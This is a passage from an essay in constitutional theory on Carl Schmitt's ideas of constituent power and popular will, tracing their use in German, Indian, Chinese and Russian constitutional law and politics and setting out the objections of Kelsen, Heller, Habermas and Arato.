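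Mouffe thinks liberalism and democracy pull in different directions, but that each needs the other as a check. Excluded people can appeal to human rights to argue for moving the boundary of who belongs to the people, as immigrants do when they demand the vote. Schmitt had expected the conflict between liberalism and democracy to destroy liberal democracy.

Mouffe drops Schmitt's assumption that a people's unity already exists and only has to be recognized. She treats it as a temporary result of politics, which people can undo. She also wants political opponents to become "adversaries", who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them.

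Mouffe distinguishes adversaries from enemies by saying that adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality, even if they disagree about what these mean. This is a thin moral consensus, and it resembles what she criticizes liberals for taking for granted. A boundary also need not involve hostility, since Norwegians and Swedes elect separate parliaments without preparing to fight each other. Mouffe shows that every democracy makes choices about membership, but this gives no guidance on which exclusions are fair.

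### Principles that parliament may not amend

Courts have made the most practical use of the distinction between constituent and amending power. Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into Länder, their basic role in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 covers democracy, the republic, federalism, the social state and the duty of public authorities to obey the law. This list includes four of the five fundamental decisions that Schmitt found in the Weimar Constitution.

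It is less clear how much Schmitt influenced the drafters. Many of them were lawyers who had worked in the Weimar Republic, so they almost certainly knew about his dispute with Anschütz. But they also remembered the Enabling Act, and the liberal delegate Thomas Dehler wanted to deny any future revolution the mask of legality. They wrote the limit on amendment into the text, as a positivist would have required, and put human dignity first, which Schmitt's theory gave them no reason to do. In 1993 the constitutional lawyer Ulrich Preuß asked in the title of an essay whether Schmitt was the father of the constitution's fathers. The resemblance between the text and Schmitt's theory justifies the question, but the drafters had enough reasons of their own to limit amendment.

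The Basic Law comes closer to Schmitt in its last article, Article 146. It provides that the Basic Law expires when the German people freely adopt another constitution. Parliament cannot remove the principles protected by Article 79(3), but the people may still replace the whole document. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in its 2009 judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon, holding that a breach of Article 79(3) also encroaches on the people's constituent power, because the people never authorized their representatives to give up the constitution's identity.

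India's constitution has no such clause. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court nevertheless decided by seven votes to six that parliament may amend any article but may not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". Historians can trace a link to the German debate through Dietrich Conrad, a jurist from Heidelberg. In a lecture at Banaras Hindu University in 1965, he asked whether parliament could use its amending power to bring back a Mughal emperor or the British Crown. His central argument, very close to Schmitt's, was that a body that gets its power from a constitution cannot use that power to destroy the constitution's foundations. The lawyer M. K. Nambyar put the argument to the Supreme Court in 1967, and in 1973 Justice H. R. Khanna, whose vote was decisive, quoted Conrad with approval.

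The Indian doctrine had sources other than Conrad. In October 1964, before Conrad's lecture, Justice J. R. Mudholkar asked in *Sajjan Singh v. State of Rajasthan* whether changing a basic feature of the constitution would count as an amendment at all. He cited a 1963 Pakistani decision on the limits of the president's power to alter that country's constitution. So Schmitt did influence the Indian doctrine, but indirectly, and Indian judges might have arrived at something similar without him.

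In 1975, after a court had annulled Indira Gandhi's election to parliament, her majority amended the constitution to put the prime minister's election beyond judicial review. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine and struck that provision down. In *Minerva Mills* (1980), it held that parliament could not use a limited amending power to make that power unlimited, which is almost the same point Schmitt had made about Article 76.

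But in both countries judges decide what is fundamental, and Schmitt did not trust courts with that task. *Constituent Power and the Law* (Colón-Ríos, 2020) shows that constitutional courts have used constituent power, a concept once used to justify revolutions, to defend their authority to invalidate amendments. A democrat can reasonably object that in 1973 seven judges settled what the Indian people had placed beyond parliament's reach, and that nobody had asked the people. But the doctrine also allowed the Court to stop a prime minister from exempting her own election from the law, which is a good argument for having some limit even if its boundaries are uncertain.

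Not every court has followed them. *Assessing Constitutional Amendment* contrasts India and Brazil, where judges regularly review amendments, with Mexico, whose Supreme Court has never developed a theory of implied limits despite decades of constant amendment. It also points out that such doctrines cannot protect a constitution that has already been fundamentally compromised. A court filled with the government's supporters is unlikely to enforce an unamendable clause against it.

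## The ruling party or leader as bearer of the people's will: China and Russia

Judges in Germany and India used the distinction between a constitution and its constitutional laws to restrain parliamentary majorities. Chen Duanhong, a constitutional lawyer at Peking University, has used it to protect the Chinese Communist Party from judges. Chinese courts cannot strike down statutes. But in 2001 the Supreme People's Court let a plaintiff, Qi Yuling, rely on her constitutional right to education, and many jurists hoped that courts would enforce other rights in the 1982 constitution. In 2008, the year the Court withdrew that ruling, Chen argued in an essay that no court can enforce the most important part of the constitution.

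### Chen Duanhong's fundamental laws

Lucas Brang, in *Carl Schmitt and the Evolution of Chinese Constitutional Theory*, shows how much the essay owes to Schmitt. Chen separates the "highest law" from the "fundamental law". The highest law is the written constitution, which stands above all other legal norms and which courts could in principle apply. The fundamental law is the political order that the text puts into legal form. Chen finds five fundamental laws in China and ranks them:

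- the Chinese people under the leadership of the party;
- socialism;
- democratic centralism, the Leninist rule that members may debate a decision beforehand but must obey it afterwards;
- modernization;
- fundamental rights.

Schmitt had also found five fundamental decisions in the Weimar Constitution, but he did not put basic rights at the bottom of a ranking.

Chen presents this as a theory of popular sovereignty. Article 2 of the constitution gives all power to the people, and he treats the people as sovereign through the party that leads them. On this view, a judge who reviewed party policy would violate the constitution. Chen also wants the party to leave revolutionary politics behind and govern through law. He warns that if jurists separate the political order from the constitution's text too sharply, the text may lose all binding force, as it did during the Cultural Revolution of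 1966–76.

He calls party leadership China's "absolute constitution", quoting Schmitt. Schmitt used that term for the actual condition of a state, not for the decision on which Schmitt's own theory rests. Party leadership is part of the constitution in this sense because the party does lead. This may be an accurate description, but any government in firm control could say the same, and it doesn't show that the people decided anything.

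Chen changes the theory further by building the party into the definition of the people. In Schmitt's account, the people can overturn their constitution at any time, and even a sovereign dictator is only their agent. If the people are by definition under the party's leadership, they cannot dismiss it. In late November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns, and some in Shanghai called on the party to step down. The government dropped most of the restrictions on 7 December, though by then the virus was spreading faster than officials could contain it. Under Schmitt's theory, one can at least ask whether such crowds were the people saying no, but Chen's definition rules that out in advance.

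Schmitt thought that an organized minority could hold constituent power, which would make the state an aristocracy. He saw elements of a new aristocracy in the one-party rule of Soviet Russia and Fascist Italy, but noted that neither regime had definitively given up appealing to the will of the people (p. 130).

### Jiang Shigong's unwritten constitution

Jiang Shigong, Chen's colleague at Peking University, defends party leadership with a different method. Critics of China often point out that the National People's Congress is the highest organ of state power on paper, but in practice approves what the party has decided. Jiang (2010) starts from this fact in *Written and Unwritten Constitutions* and replies that every country has constitutional rules outside its text. American judges, for example, strike down statutes although no clause expressly gives them this power. In China he finds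 such rules in the party's own constitution, in conventions, in doctrine and in certain statutes.

Jiang puts party leadership first because it is older than the written constitution. When China adopted its first constitution in 1954, the revolution had already produced a government of the Communist Party and smaller allied parties. China has thoroughly revised the constitution three times since then and has remained the same state. He concludes that party leadership constitutes China and that the written constitution only affirms this leadership.

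Jiang then adapts the medieval doctrine of the king's two bodies, which he knows from Kantorowicz, and argues that the Chinese people's sovereignty also has two bodies. The party represents the people as a political movement, and it has their support because of its ideals, its historical mission and the class interests it serves. The congress represents them as individual citizens with rights. The party makes the political decision and the congress gives it legal form, so the congress has to be a "rubber stamp", a term Jiang himself uses. He thinks the arrangement still restrains the party, because its will must pass through a legal process. He compares the 1975 constitution to absolute monarchy and those of 1954 and 1982 to constitutional monarchy.

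The American comparison weakens Jiang's argument. Judicial review matters because judges can refuse to apply what Congress has passed. A legislature that always has to agree may slow the party down or make it put its wishes in writing, but cannot stop the party. Brang also finds no criterion in Jiang's work for distinguishing unconstitutional interference by the party from a new constitutional convention. Jiang says his approach is empirical and value-free, but *China's Unwritten Constitution* disputes this because the approach has strong ideological implications.

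Jiang does not cite Schmitt in the 2010 article, but he clearly draws on him elsewhere. In a passage that Brang quotes, Jiang writes that a constitution cannot guarantee itself and depends on a political power beyond the law, and he refers to Schmitt's dispute with Kelsen.

### The New Left and its liberal critics

The writers known as the New Left attacked market reform in the 1990s for making China unequal. *How China's New Left Embraced the State* (Ownby, 2024) describes how they went from criticizing the regime to supporting it. One Chinese socialist complained to Ownby that people who now call themselves leftists are really on the extreme right.

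These writers mostly use Schmitt's ideas about enemies and emergencies, not his constitutional theory. Zhang Xudong, a literary scholar, argued in 2014 that a sovereign must sometimes decide outside the law to preserve the state. He counted both the economic reforms and the 1989 suppression of the Tiananmen protests as such decisions. The suppression is an awkward example for anyone who also accepts Schmitt's account of acclamation, because crowds had been gathering in Beijing for weeks. Calling the government's decision sovereign assumes that the government spoke for the people and the crowds did not.

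Ji Weidong, a liberal legal scholar, objects that Schmitt never explains who represents the political will or who authorizes them. If elections cannot measure what the people want, a usurper can claim their support at any moment. Ji concludes that where citizens disagree about substance, a decision is legitimate only if it follows agreed procedures. He still values Schmitt's constitutional theory as a cautionary example.

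Gao Quanxi, another liberal, accepts more of the theory. He agrees with Chen and Jiang that a state begins with a political founding, and he thinks it naive to ask Chinese courts for constitutional review under present conditions. But he argues that the founding has to end. In his view, a successful revolution needs a "counter-revolution" that keeps its results and binds the founders by law, and China has not had one. He writes that Chinese people have known Mao's question about friends and enemies since childhood but lack equality before the law. Brang replies that Gao assumes history leads to liberal constitutionalism, although the party-state may already be stable without it. That is a fair criticism of Gao's view of history, but it does not support Chen's position. Chen also wants the party to leave revolutionary politics behind, and he does not say how citizens could tell that it had.

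### Do homogeneity and acclamation fit China?

*Schmitt Fever*, by Xie Libin and Haig Patapan (2020), divides Chinese readers of Schmitt into the New Left, the liberals and the "China Path" scholars, who defend the existing institutions. Xie and Patapan have since argued that two parts of Schmitt's theory, homogeneity and acclamation, fit China badly. Mao divided the population into the people and their enemies, but the party has admitted business owners since 2002, and the constitution recognizes many ethnic groups and rejects "Han chauvinism", the dominance of the ethnic majority. Crowds acclaimed Mao while the National People's Congress did not meet for a decade, whereas the 1982 constitution relies on elections and regular sessions.

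The argument about homogeneity now looks weaker. On 12 March 2026 the congress adopted a law on ethnic unity whose central aim is to "forge" a common consciousness of the Chinese nation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law* (2026), the law requires pre-school education in Mandarin and obliges authorities and firms to display Chinese characters more prominently than minority scripts. The new law also omits the warning against majority chauvinism found in the 1984 law on ethnic autonomy, which had provided for teaching in minority languages.

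Chinese officials reject the charge of assimilation. Bayanqolu, who chairs the congress's ethnic affairs committee, said that deputies had submitted more than 700 motions and proposals for such a law (Global Times, *Chinese official rejects 'assimilation' smears over ethnic unity and progress promotion law*, 2026). The law also bans discrimination against any ethnic group, according to Xinhua's *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect* (2026), and the state still recognizes 56 groups, with minorities making up 8.89 per cent of the population. So Xie and Patapan are right that China has not defined its people as Han. But Schmitt thought a shared history and a will to share it could make a nation, even without common descent. A government that sets out to produce this kind of unity is closer to his view than the constitution's wording suggests.

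None of this shows that anyone drafted the law with Schmitt in mind. The Council on Foreign Relations traces the policy to a 2014 party conference on ethnic affairs and does not mention Schmitt. If the state still has to forge the nation's common consciousness, as the law implies, it is also harder for the party's Schmittian defenders to maintain that a united people already existed and chose the state.

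Xie and Patapan rely too much on the form of elections in their discussion of acclamation. Voters directly elect only the lowest congresses, which elect those above them, and the party controls nominations. The national congress passed the ethnic unity law by 2,756 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions, as Dang reported in *China* (2026). In 2018 it abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2. These votes resemble applause more than deliberation, but deputies cast them, so they aren't the acclamation of an assembled people.

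The party instead claims to learn what people want through consultation before and after decisions, as well as through elections. It calls this system "whole-process people's democracy", the subject of *A Democratic Consultative Constitutionalism for Marxist-Leninist (Socialist) Political Systems* (Backer, 2026). Xie and Patapan are therefore right that the party does not rest its authority on cheering crowds. But this matters less than they suppose, because Schmitt also accepted tacit consent. People can give it just by taking part in public life (p. 139), so the Chinese constitution easily meets this very lenient standard.

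The extent of Schmitt's influence on Chinese policy is uncertain. Chen and Jiang have clearly read and used him, and Atanassow, Kaiser and colleagues call him a prominent influence on Chinese thinking about public law. A 2018 amendment moved the provision on the party's leadership from the preamble into Article 1 of the constitution, a change that Chen's theory supports, but Brang hesitates to call this a victory for Chen's school. Flora Sapio, in The China Story's *Carl Schmitt in China*, warns against attributing Schmitt's popularity there to the state.

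The closest link between Schmitt's ideas and Chinese policy is in Hong Kong. Chen cited Schmitt in 2018 when he argued that the state's survival takes priority over ordinary constitutional rules there, and in June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. However, the Hong Kong government had already tried to pass such a law in 2003 and given up after a mass protest, so Beijing had reasons to want one that did not depend on Schmitt.

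### Sovereign democracy and the "deep people"

In Russia, the president is said to carry the people's will. Vladislav Surkov, then deputy head of Vladimir Putin's administration, promoted the phrase "sovereign democracy" from 2006. He meant a political order in which the Russian nation chooses and directs its authorities without foreign guidance. In 2004, protests in Ukraine had overturned a rigged election that the Kremlin's preferred candidate claimed to have won, and Russian officials blamed the West for the protests.

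Surkov went further in a 2019 newspaper article, "Putin's Long State". He wrote that beneath the visible public there is a "deep people" that opinion polls and propaganda cannot reach, and that Putin's great strength is that he hears and understands them. In his account, Russia has parliaments and parties much as a person keeps good clothes for visitors, but its people trust only the leader. This comes close to Schmitt's identity of ruler and ruled. But if polls cannot reach the deep people, there is no way to discover that the ruler has misheard them.

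The political scientist Ivan Krastev traced sovereign democracy to Schmitt as early as 2006. The ideas are similar, but Surkov had Russian sources too, including the émigré philosopher Ivan Ilyin, whom he quoted. Valery Zorkin, president of Russia's Constitutional Court, argued in 2018 that small changes could repair the constitution's defects, including its bias towards the executive, and warned against replacing it. His court has also defended Russia's constitutional identity against the European Court of Human Rights. Both positions resemble Schmitt's, but they may have other sources too, since in 2015 the court cited the German Federal Constitutional Court for support.

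Alexander Dugin, a far-right philosopher, undoubtedly draws on Schmitt. In 1992 he published an essay on five lessons he thought Russia should learn from him. They cover the primacy of politics, friends and enemies, the exception, large spaces dominated by one power, and the partisan fighter, but not acclamation. Western journalists have often described Dugin as Putin's ideologist, but he has held no government office, and he lost his post at Moscow State University in 2014.

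The fullest study, David Lewis's *Russia's New Authoritarianism* (2020), uses Schmitt to interpret Putin's system. IERES, a research institute at George Washington University, says the book highlights an "affinity" between Russian illiberalism and Schmitt's ideas on sovereignty and the exception, with the courts and the annexation of Crimea as its cases. In an interview with the Illiberalism Studies Program, Lewis discusses the contrast between order and chaos as one of the regime's main claims to legitimacy. The regime can make this claim without a theory of constituent power, since many Russians remembered the 1990s as chaos.

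*Carl Schmitt and the Putin Regime*, a 2024 student paper from the Illiberalism Studies Program, reports that Lewis also argues Schmitt's ideas appealed to Russian thinkers and even appeared in some constitutional amendments. The paper asks whether scholars are finding theoretical links that do not exist. Dugin's link to Schmitt is documented, but the evidence for Surkov and Zorkin is mostly that their ideas resemble his. That resemblance makes Schmitt useful for analysing what they say, but it does not show that he was their source.

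### The Russian vote of 2020

On 15 January 2020 Putin proposed changes to the constitution and said that citizens should vote on them. The constitution did not require a popular vote. Amendments to the chapters concerned needed only the approval of two-thirds of the lower house, three-quarters of the upper house and the legislatures of two-thirds of the regions. By 13 March both houses and the regional legislatures had approved the changes. Putin signed the amending law the next day, and the Constitutional Court endorsed it two days later. The court held that parliament could seek a popular vote to give its decision constitutional legitimacy, even though the constitution did not provide for one.

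Under the law, its amendments would take effect only if more than half of those voting approved. The vote was binding in this narrow sense, but only because parliament had chosen to make it so. It was not legally a referendum, so the usual minimum turnout of half the electorate did not apply. Bookshops were already selling the amended constitution before voting began.

Voters had to say yes or no to about 200 changes at once. Anderson recalls in *John Anderson reviews 'Russia's New Authoritarianism'* (2020) that the authorities promoted the package as a defence of traditional values, social guarantees and Russian sovereignty. It defined marriage as the union of a man and a woman and promised regular increases in pensions. But the most prominent change reset the count of Putin's terms so that he could stand again in 2024 and 2030. In March, the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster,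 found that 48 per cent supported the reset and 47 per cent opposed it. A voter who wanted both the pension guarantee and a new president could not express that on the ballot.

Officials postponed the vote from April because of the pandemic and spread it over seven days, from 25 June to 1 July. Some polling stations were tables in courtyards, and observers struggled to watch ballot boxes for a week. The official turnout was 68 per cent, with 77.9 per cent voting yes and 21.3 per cent no.

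Sergey Shpilkin, a physicist who studies Russian elections, compared results from individual polling stations. Where turnout was moderate, the ratio of yes to no votes was fairly steady, but as reported turnout rose, almost all of the additional votes were yes. Assuming the ratio should have stayed the same, he estimated that about 22 million of the 57.7 million yes votes were anomalous. This assumption may be too strict, since loyal regions can have high turnout and employers can press real people to vote. But he and two colleagues, Dmitry Kobak and Maxim Pshenichnikov, also found that too many stations reported round percentages, such as exactly 75 or 80, which happens when officials aim at a target instead of counting honestly.

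If one subtracts Shpilkin's 22 million votes, yes still wins with about two-thirds of the vote, but turnout falls below half. The falsification was probably not needed to win, but it made a divided electorate, in which many people did not vote, look like a nation that had made a clear decision.

Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the result in effect a triumphant referendum on trust in the president. The vote allowed Putin to attribute the reset to the people. Without it, his right to stay in office would have rested on parliament, where the deputy and former cosmonaut Valentina Tereshkova had proposed the reset only the day before the final reading. Schmitt had called a similar measure, the Reichstag's extension of Ebert's term, an act of sovereignty (p. 155).

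Only one region, the Nenets district on the Arctic coast, voted no. About 55 per cent of voters there rejected the amendments, largely because they were angry about a plan to merge the district with the neighbouring Arkhangelsk region. Officials soon dropped the merger, but the amended constitution took effect in Nenets on 4 July, as in the rest of Russia.

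## The case of the liberal and procedural critics

Ji Weidong objects that a usurper can claim the people's support whenever no agreed procedure measures it. This objection has a long history in Germany. Schmitt met a version of it in the work of Hans Kelsen, his chief opponent on democracy, whose theory of norms he also rejected. Kelsen helped draft Austria's constitution of 1920 and served on the country's constitutional court until 1930. *The Making of Kelsen's Concept of Democracy* (2026) connects Kelsen's view of the nation with his early life in Prague and Vienna, two cities of a multiethnic empire, and traces how a short essay of 1920 grew into *The Essence and Value of Democracy* (1929).

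### Kelsen on majorities and the people

Jacobson and Schlink's *Weimar* includes much of Kelsen's 1929 text in English. Kelsen begins with the resentment people feel at obeying someone no better than themselves. He argues that a society needs binding rules, so the most anyone can ask is to obey only rules they have agreed to. Unanimity would secure this when people first create an order. Once the order exists, requiring unanimity has the opposite effect, because one person could hold everyone else to a rule they now reject.

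Kelsen concluded that a simple majority protects the most freedom. Suppose 100 citizens live under a rule. If 51 votes can change it, the rule can bind at most 50 of them against their will. If a change takes 67 votes, 34 citizens can keep the rule in force against the will of the other 66. Kelsen did not base his conclusion on the idea that more votes outweigh fewer, because he thought this would only turn "might makes right" into a legal principle.

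Schmitt's retort about ninety corrupt people ruling over ten honourable ones (p. 280) does not answer the argument from freedom, since a corrupt man also loses something when others rule him. It also requires someone to decide who is corrupt. Kelsen thought anyone who knew the absolute truth about politics would have no reason to consult the voters. He thought democracy made sense because our opponents might be right, so a minority must keep its basic rights and its chance of becoming the majority.

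Kelsen applied his theory consistently, writing in 1932 that democrats must not set up a dictatorship to save democracy, even from a majority that wants to destroy it. Schmitt could fairly object that such a theory leaves democrats helpless once their enemies have won.

Kelsen's second argument concerned the people itself. He saw society as a bundle of groups divided by nationality, religion and economic interest. They formed one people only because one legal order applied to them, and that order governed only part of what each person did. The people who rule are also far fewer than the people who obey. Children and most foreigners cannot vote, many citizens who can vote do not, and many voters follow someone else's lead. The few who form their own political judgement have influence mainly through parties.

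Kelsen distrusted anyone who appealed to a common will above the parties. He suspected that such appeals usually served a single interest group that wanted to rule without bargaining. Parties at least bring conflicting interests into the open, where their representatives can reach a compromise.

Schmitt answered that a people must already be united to make a legal order, so that order cannot be what unites them. The imperial constitution fell in November 1918, but the Germans remained a people. Kelsen could have replied that most German law stayed in force and the officials who applied it stayed in office, so the revolution did not show what would be left of a people without any law.

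Kelsen still saw a need for some homogeneity. Majority and minority can bargain only if they understand each other, and he thought this required a fairly uniform culture and, above all, a common language. But where several nations shared a state, he wanted each to run its own cultural affairs through its own representative body, so nobody would have to move or assimilate.

### Heller on inequality and fair play

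Hermann Heller, a Social Democratic jurist, thought Kelsen had left democracy defenceless and Schmitt wanted to destroy it. He had taken up arms against the Kapp Putsch, an attempted right-wing coup in March 1920. In the Prussian case of 1932 he represented the Social Democrats of the Prussian parliament, with Schmitt on the other side.

In his 1928 essay "Political Democracy and Social Homogeneity", Heller agreed that democracy needs some homogeneity, but he meant a state of mind. People still quarrel, but a sense of "we" keeps their quarrels within bounds. He denied that this sense has any single source. Language, culture and a common political history had been its most important sources in modern Europe, but he thought economic inequality was now the greatest threat to it.

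A worker and a factory owner each had one vote, but the owner's class could finance parties and control newspapers, films and universities. It could thus achieve what Heller called a "dictatorship of content" without changing any democratic form. He described this power as anonymous and irresponsible. Schmitt wrote of similar hidden powers in the same year (p. 275), but he trusted a united people to withstand them. Heller thought workers would stop feeling part of the people if the rules never gave them a chance of winning.

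Heller also disagreed with Schmitt about what parliament rested on. Schmitt thought it was the belief that open debate leads to the truth, a belief hardly anyone still held. Heller thought it was the more modest belief among opponents that they have enough in common to reach agreements, which leads them to give each other what he called, in English, "fair play". A party that loses this belief stops debating its opponents and dictates to them. It is easier to observe whether parties accept defeat than whether a people shares a substance.

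Heller also objected to Schmitt's distinction between friend and enemy. He accepted that a state must be ready to use deadly force against those who attack it. But if politics consisted only of fighting enemies, the daily work of holding a country together would not be political. He remarked that the word "politics" comes from *polis*, the Greek for city, not from *polemos*, war.

Schmitt could have replied that Heller's homogeneity was as vague as his own, since Heller admitted that nobody can say definitively what produces or destroys the sense of "we". He could have added that few things divide people more than redistribution, so a country may need to be united before it can become more equal. Sweden's history supports both men's arguments. In the 1920s it had one of the worst strike records in Europe, and in 1938 its unions and employers agreed on rules for settling disputes. But most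 Swedes were Lutherans who spoke the same language. Heller's version still has the clear advantage that a government can reduce inequality without expelling any of its citizens.

### In defence of the secret ballot

Kelsen thought that only a parliament would respect a constitutional rule that protects a minority by requiring a two-thirds vote. When the people themselves assemble, as they do in acclamation, everyone is in his view too aware of who is physically stronger, and the larger side will not hold back just because the rules require it.

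The secret ballot removes the pressure to vote as someone else wants. Schmitt complained that the voting booth turns a citizen into a private man, but voters without a booth have often had to obey someone else. After the British general election of 1868, landlords in west Wales evicted tenants who had voted Liberal. A parliamentary committee heard evidence about the evictions, and Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872.

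Chile provides a more systematic test. Parties there printed their own ballot papers, so a landlord could see which one his workers used, until the state introduced a single official ballot in 1958. In *Land and Power* (2008), the economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson compared districts before and after the change. Right-wing parties, which the landlords favoured, had done much better where many farm workers depended on a landlord. After the reform this difference disappeared. Landlords had evidently controlled a good part of the vote under the old system.

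Schmitt points out that a voter may tell anyone how he voted (p. 274), but he overlooks that a voter who used the booth cannot prove it. The voter can promise his landlord one thing and do another, and the landlord cannot check. This makes threats and bribes less effective, which benefits the public as well as the voter.

Schmitt had conceded that the secret ballot was justified against official pressure, so his best reply would be that a free people no longer needs it. But employers, neighbours and party members can also put pressure on voters, and no state has eliminated that pressure. He could also say, as Mill did, that a voter who answers to nobody may vote selfishly. This is a real risk, but citizens can reduce it by arguing in public before they vote, which the secret ballot still allows.

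Kelsen closed his book with the trial of Jesus in the Gospel of John. Pilate asks what truth is, then lets the people choose which prisoner to free, and they call for Barabbas, a thief. Kelsen would accept this as an argument against democracy only from people as certain of their political truth as Jesus was of his. He called the event a plebiscite, but it was an acclamation, since anyone who preferred Jesus would have had to shout so in a hostile crowd. In *Political Theology* Schmitt had mocked liberals who would answer the question "Christ or Barabbas?" by adjourning the meeting or appointing a commission, but an adjournment would have done no harm in this case.

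### Who guards the constitution?

Schmitt's limits on amendment also need someone to enforce them. Arato (2000), in *Carl Schmitt and the Revival of the Doctrine of the Constituent Power*, observes that Schmitt does not explain in *Constitutional Theory* how anyone would invalidate an amendment that went too far. The English people might well rise against a Parliament that voted to establish soviets, but they would be much less likely to protest in the streets over a change in the separation of powers.

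In an essay of 1929 and a book of 1931, both called *The Guardian of the Constitution*, Schmitt filled this gap by giving the task to the President. He ruled out a constitutional court. Any judge could refuse to apply a law that plainly violated the text, but if people disagreed about whether it did, the judges would be deciding what the constitution is, and Schmitt thought they had no right to do so.

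Kelsen replied in 1931 that nobody should be a judge in his own case. The President's measures under Article 48 were the ones most likely to violate the constitution, so he was a poor choice to check them. Kelsen admitted that constitutional judges make political choices, but argued that every judge who applies a general rule to a case does too, and that they differ only in degree. He also did not believe that an election between parties produces a neutral spokesman for the whole people. Hindenburg, for example, had won in 1925 with less than half the vote.

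Lars Vinx, in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, separates two tasks of a constitutional "guardian", protecting people's rights and protecting a political order. Schmitt appealed to rights to limit parliament, which he said could not abolish freedom of speech even by a two-thirds majority. But he let the President override nearly everything in an emergency. He held that the President could suspend only the seven rights listed in Article 48, but could still infringe others in particular cases. He cited a member of the Weimar Assembly who thought the article would permit the use of poison gas against rioters.

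Vinx expects Schmitt's defenders to answer that the people's founding decision matters more than individual rights. He responds that the theory also fails as a theory of democracy. Those who reject the majority's chosen order become enemies and lose their say in settling the most important question. Even afterwards, members of a minority cannot take part freely if the executive may act against them at any moment without legal control. Vinx raises the same worry about the American lawyers Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who think that only public opinion can restrain a president in a crisis.

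Schmitt's defenders can point to the Reichstag of 1932, which could not have guarded the constitution because Nazis and Communists together held a majority and agreed on little except hostility to the republic. But Hindenburg, the president Schmitt regarded as the constitution's guardian, appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933, which lends support to Kelsen's warning about the presidency.

This dispute rests on a more basic one about whether law can restrain power at all. In *Carl Schmitt: The End of Law* (1999), William Scheuerman concedes to Schmitt that general rules never settle every case, but denies that this makes the rule of law an illusion. A rule that police need a warrant to enter a house leaves some cases in doubt, but the police usually know what it forbids.

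Dyzenhaus finds a similar difficulty in the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes's sovereign must obey the laws of nature, but he also decides for his subjects what those laws require, so they cannot hold him to them. In Dyzenhaus's reading, Schmitt's leader decides what unites the people, and the only test of his decision is whether the people acclaim it. This test is especially weak because the leader also decides who does not belong to the people, and those he excludes are the most likely to have objected.

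Schmitt would ask who interprets the law if the leader does not. Some person always will, but interpreters are not all equal. A judge normally has to publish reasons, and another court may overturn the ruling, while a cheering crowd gives no reasons and its decision cannot be appealed.

### Popular sovereignty without a single will

In 1908 the sociologist Max Weber wrote to a friend that he had long since stopped believing in the "will of the people", which he called a fiction (Stanton 2016, *Popular Sovereignty in an Age of Mass Democracy*). Jürgen Habermas agreed that no such single will exists, but he wanted to keep popular sovereignty. In "Popular Sovereignty as Procedure" (1988) and *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he looked for it in the way citizens form their opinions and turn them into law.

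In Habermas's account, people first notice problems in everyday life and discuss them in associations, newspapers and protests. These discussions put pressure on parliament, where members must answer objections before they pass a law, which then binds courts and officials. No single person or assembly in this process embodies the people. A majority vote interrupts the argument because a decision is needed, but the losers can resume it afterwards.

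Schmitt assigned basic rights to the liberal part of a constitution, which limits democracy from outside. Habermas argues that they are part of popular sovereignty, because a public cannot form a will unless it can speak and meet freely.

Schmitt could object that discussion does not end by itself and that in an emergency somebody must decide. Habermas can accept that, since his theory is about how parliaments and cabinets reach their decisions. He is more vulnerable on his standard of validity, which holds that a rule is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in a rational discussion. No actual public has ever held such a discussion, so someone has to judge what people would have agreed to. A philosopher or a court could misuse that role much as a leader can misuse the claim to know what the people want.

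Lucia Rubinelli argues in *Constituent Power* (2020) that Schmitt also changed the idea he took from Sieyès. In her reading, Sieyès introduced constituent power as an alternative to sovereignty. The nation authorizes a constitution and leaves government to others, so nobody holds unlimited power. Schmitt merged constituent power with sovereignty into an unlimited will that remains above the constitution. Sieyès's later career supports this reading. In 1795 he told the French National Convention that unlimited powers were a monster in politics, and proposed a special jury to strike down unconstitutional acts.

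Schmitt also had evidence for his reading of Sieyès, who did place the nation in the state of nature. He quoted Sieyès fairly, though for his own purpose. Rubinelli's history shows that one can distinguish constituent from constituted power without believing in an unlimited will, but it does not refute Schmitt's theory.

### A founding in stages

Andrew Arato, a Hungarian-born political theorist, applied this way of thinking to constitution-making. As Arato reads Schmitt, constituent power can act only through a sovereign dictatorship, because Schmitt saw no other alternative to anarchy or civil war between the end of one legal order and the start of the next. The American revolutionaries had found another alternative by letting the people act through conventions, so the people always had some institution and never returned to the state of nature.

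In later books, including *Post Sovereign Constitution Making* (2016), Arato set out a procedure in stages. The old rulers and the opposition meet at a round table, where nobody may claim to be the people. They agree on an interim constitution and hold a free election. The elected assembly then writes the final constitution under rules set by the interim one, and a court can check that the assembly followed them. Arato borrows from the French philosopher Claude Lefort, who held that in a democracy the place of power is empty and that anyone who fills it does so only for a time. Magalhães, in *The Legitimacy of Modern Democracy*, also turns to Lefort. He reads Schmitt as a neo-authoritarian populist but also has reservations about Kelsen's pluralism.

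South Africa is the model case. In 1993 the apartheid government, the African National Congress and other parties agreed on an interim constitution with 34 principles that the final text had to meet. South Africans of all races voted in April 1994, and the parliament they elected drafted the final constitution. In September 1996 the Constitutional Court refused to approve it, partly because it gave the provinces too little power. Parliament revised the text, and the court accepted it in December.

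Arato compares such foundings with others using a scheme by the philosopher János Kis. The scheme classifies foundings by whether the old regime's claim to rule survived and whether its law did.

| | The law continues | The law is broken |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim to rule survives** | Reform | Peru under Fujimori (1992), Russia under Yeltsin (1993) |
| **The claim to rule collapses** | Spain, Poland, Hungary, South Africa | Revolution |

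Arato added Peru and Russia, where elected presidents broke the law and then obtained new constitutions. He criticizes Bruce Ackerman, the liberal whom Kalyvas cited, for recommending to Boris Yeltsin in Russia and Lech Wałęsa in Poland that the president lead the making of a constitution. Arato thinks this went further than Schmitt, who had not recommended that method in *Constitutional Theory*.

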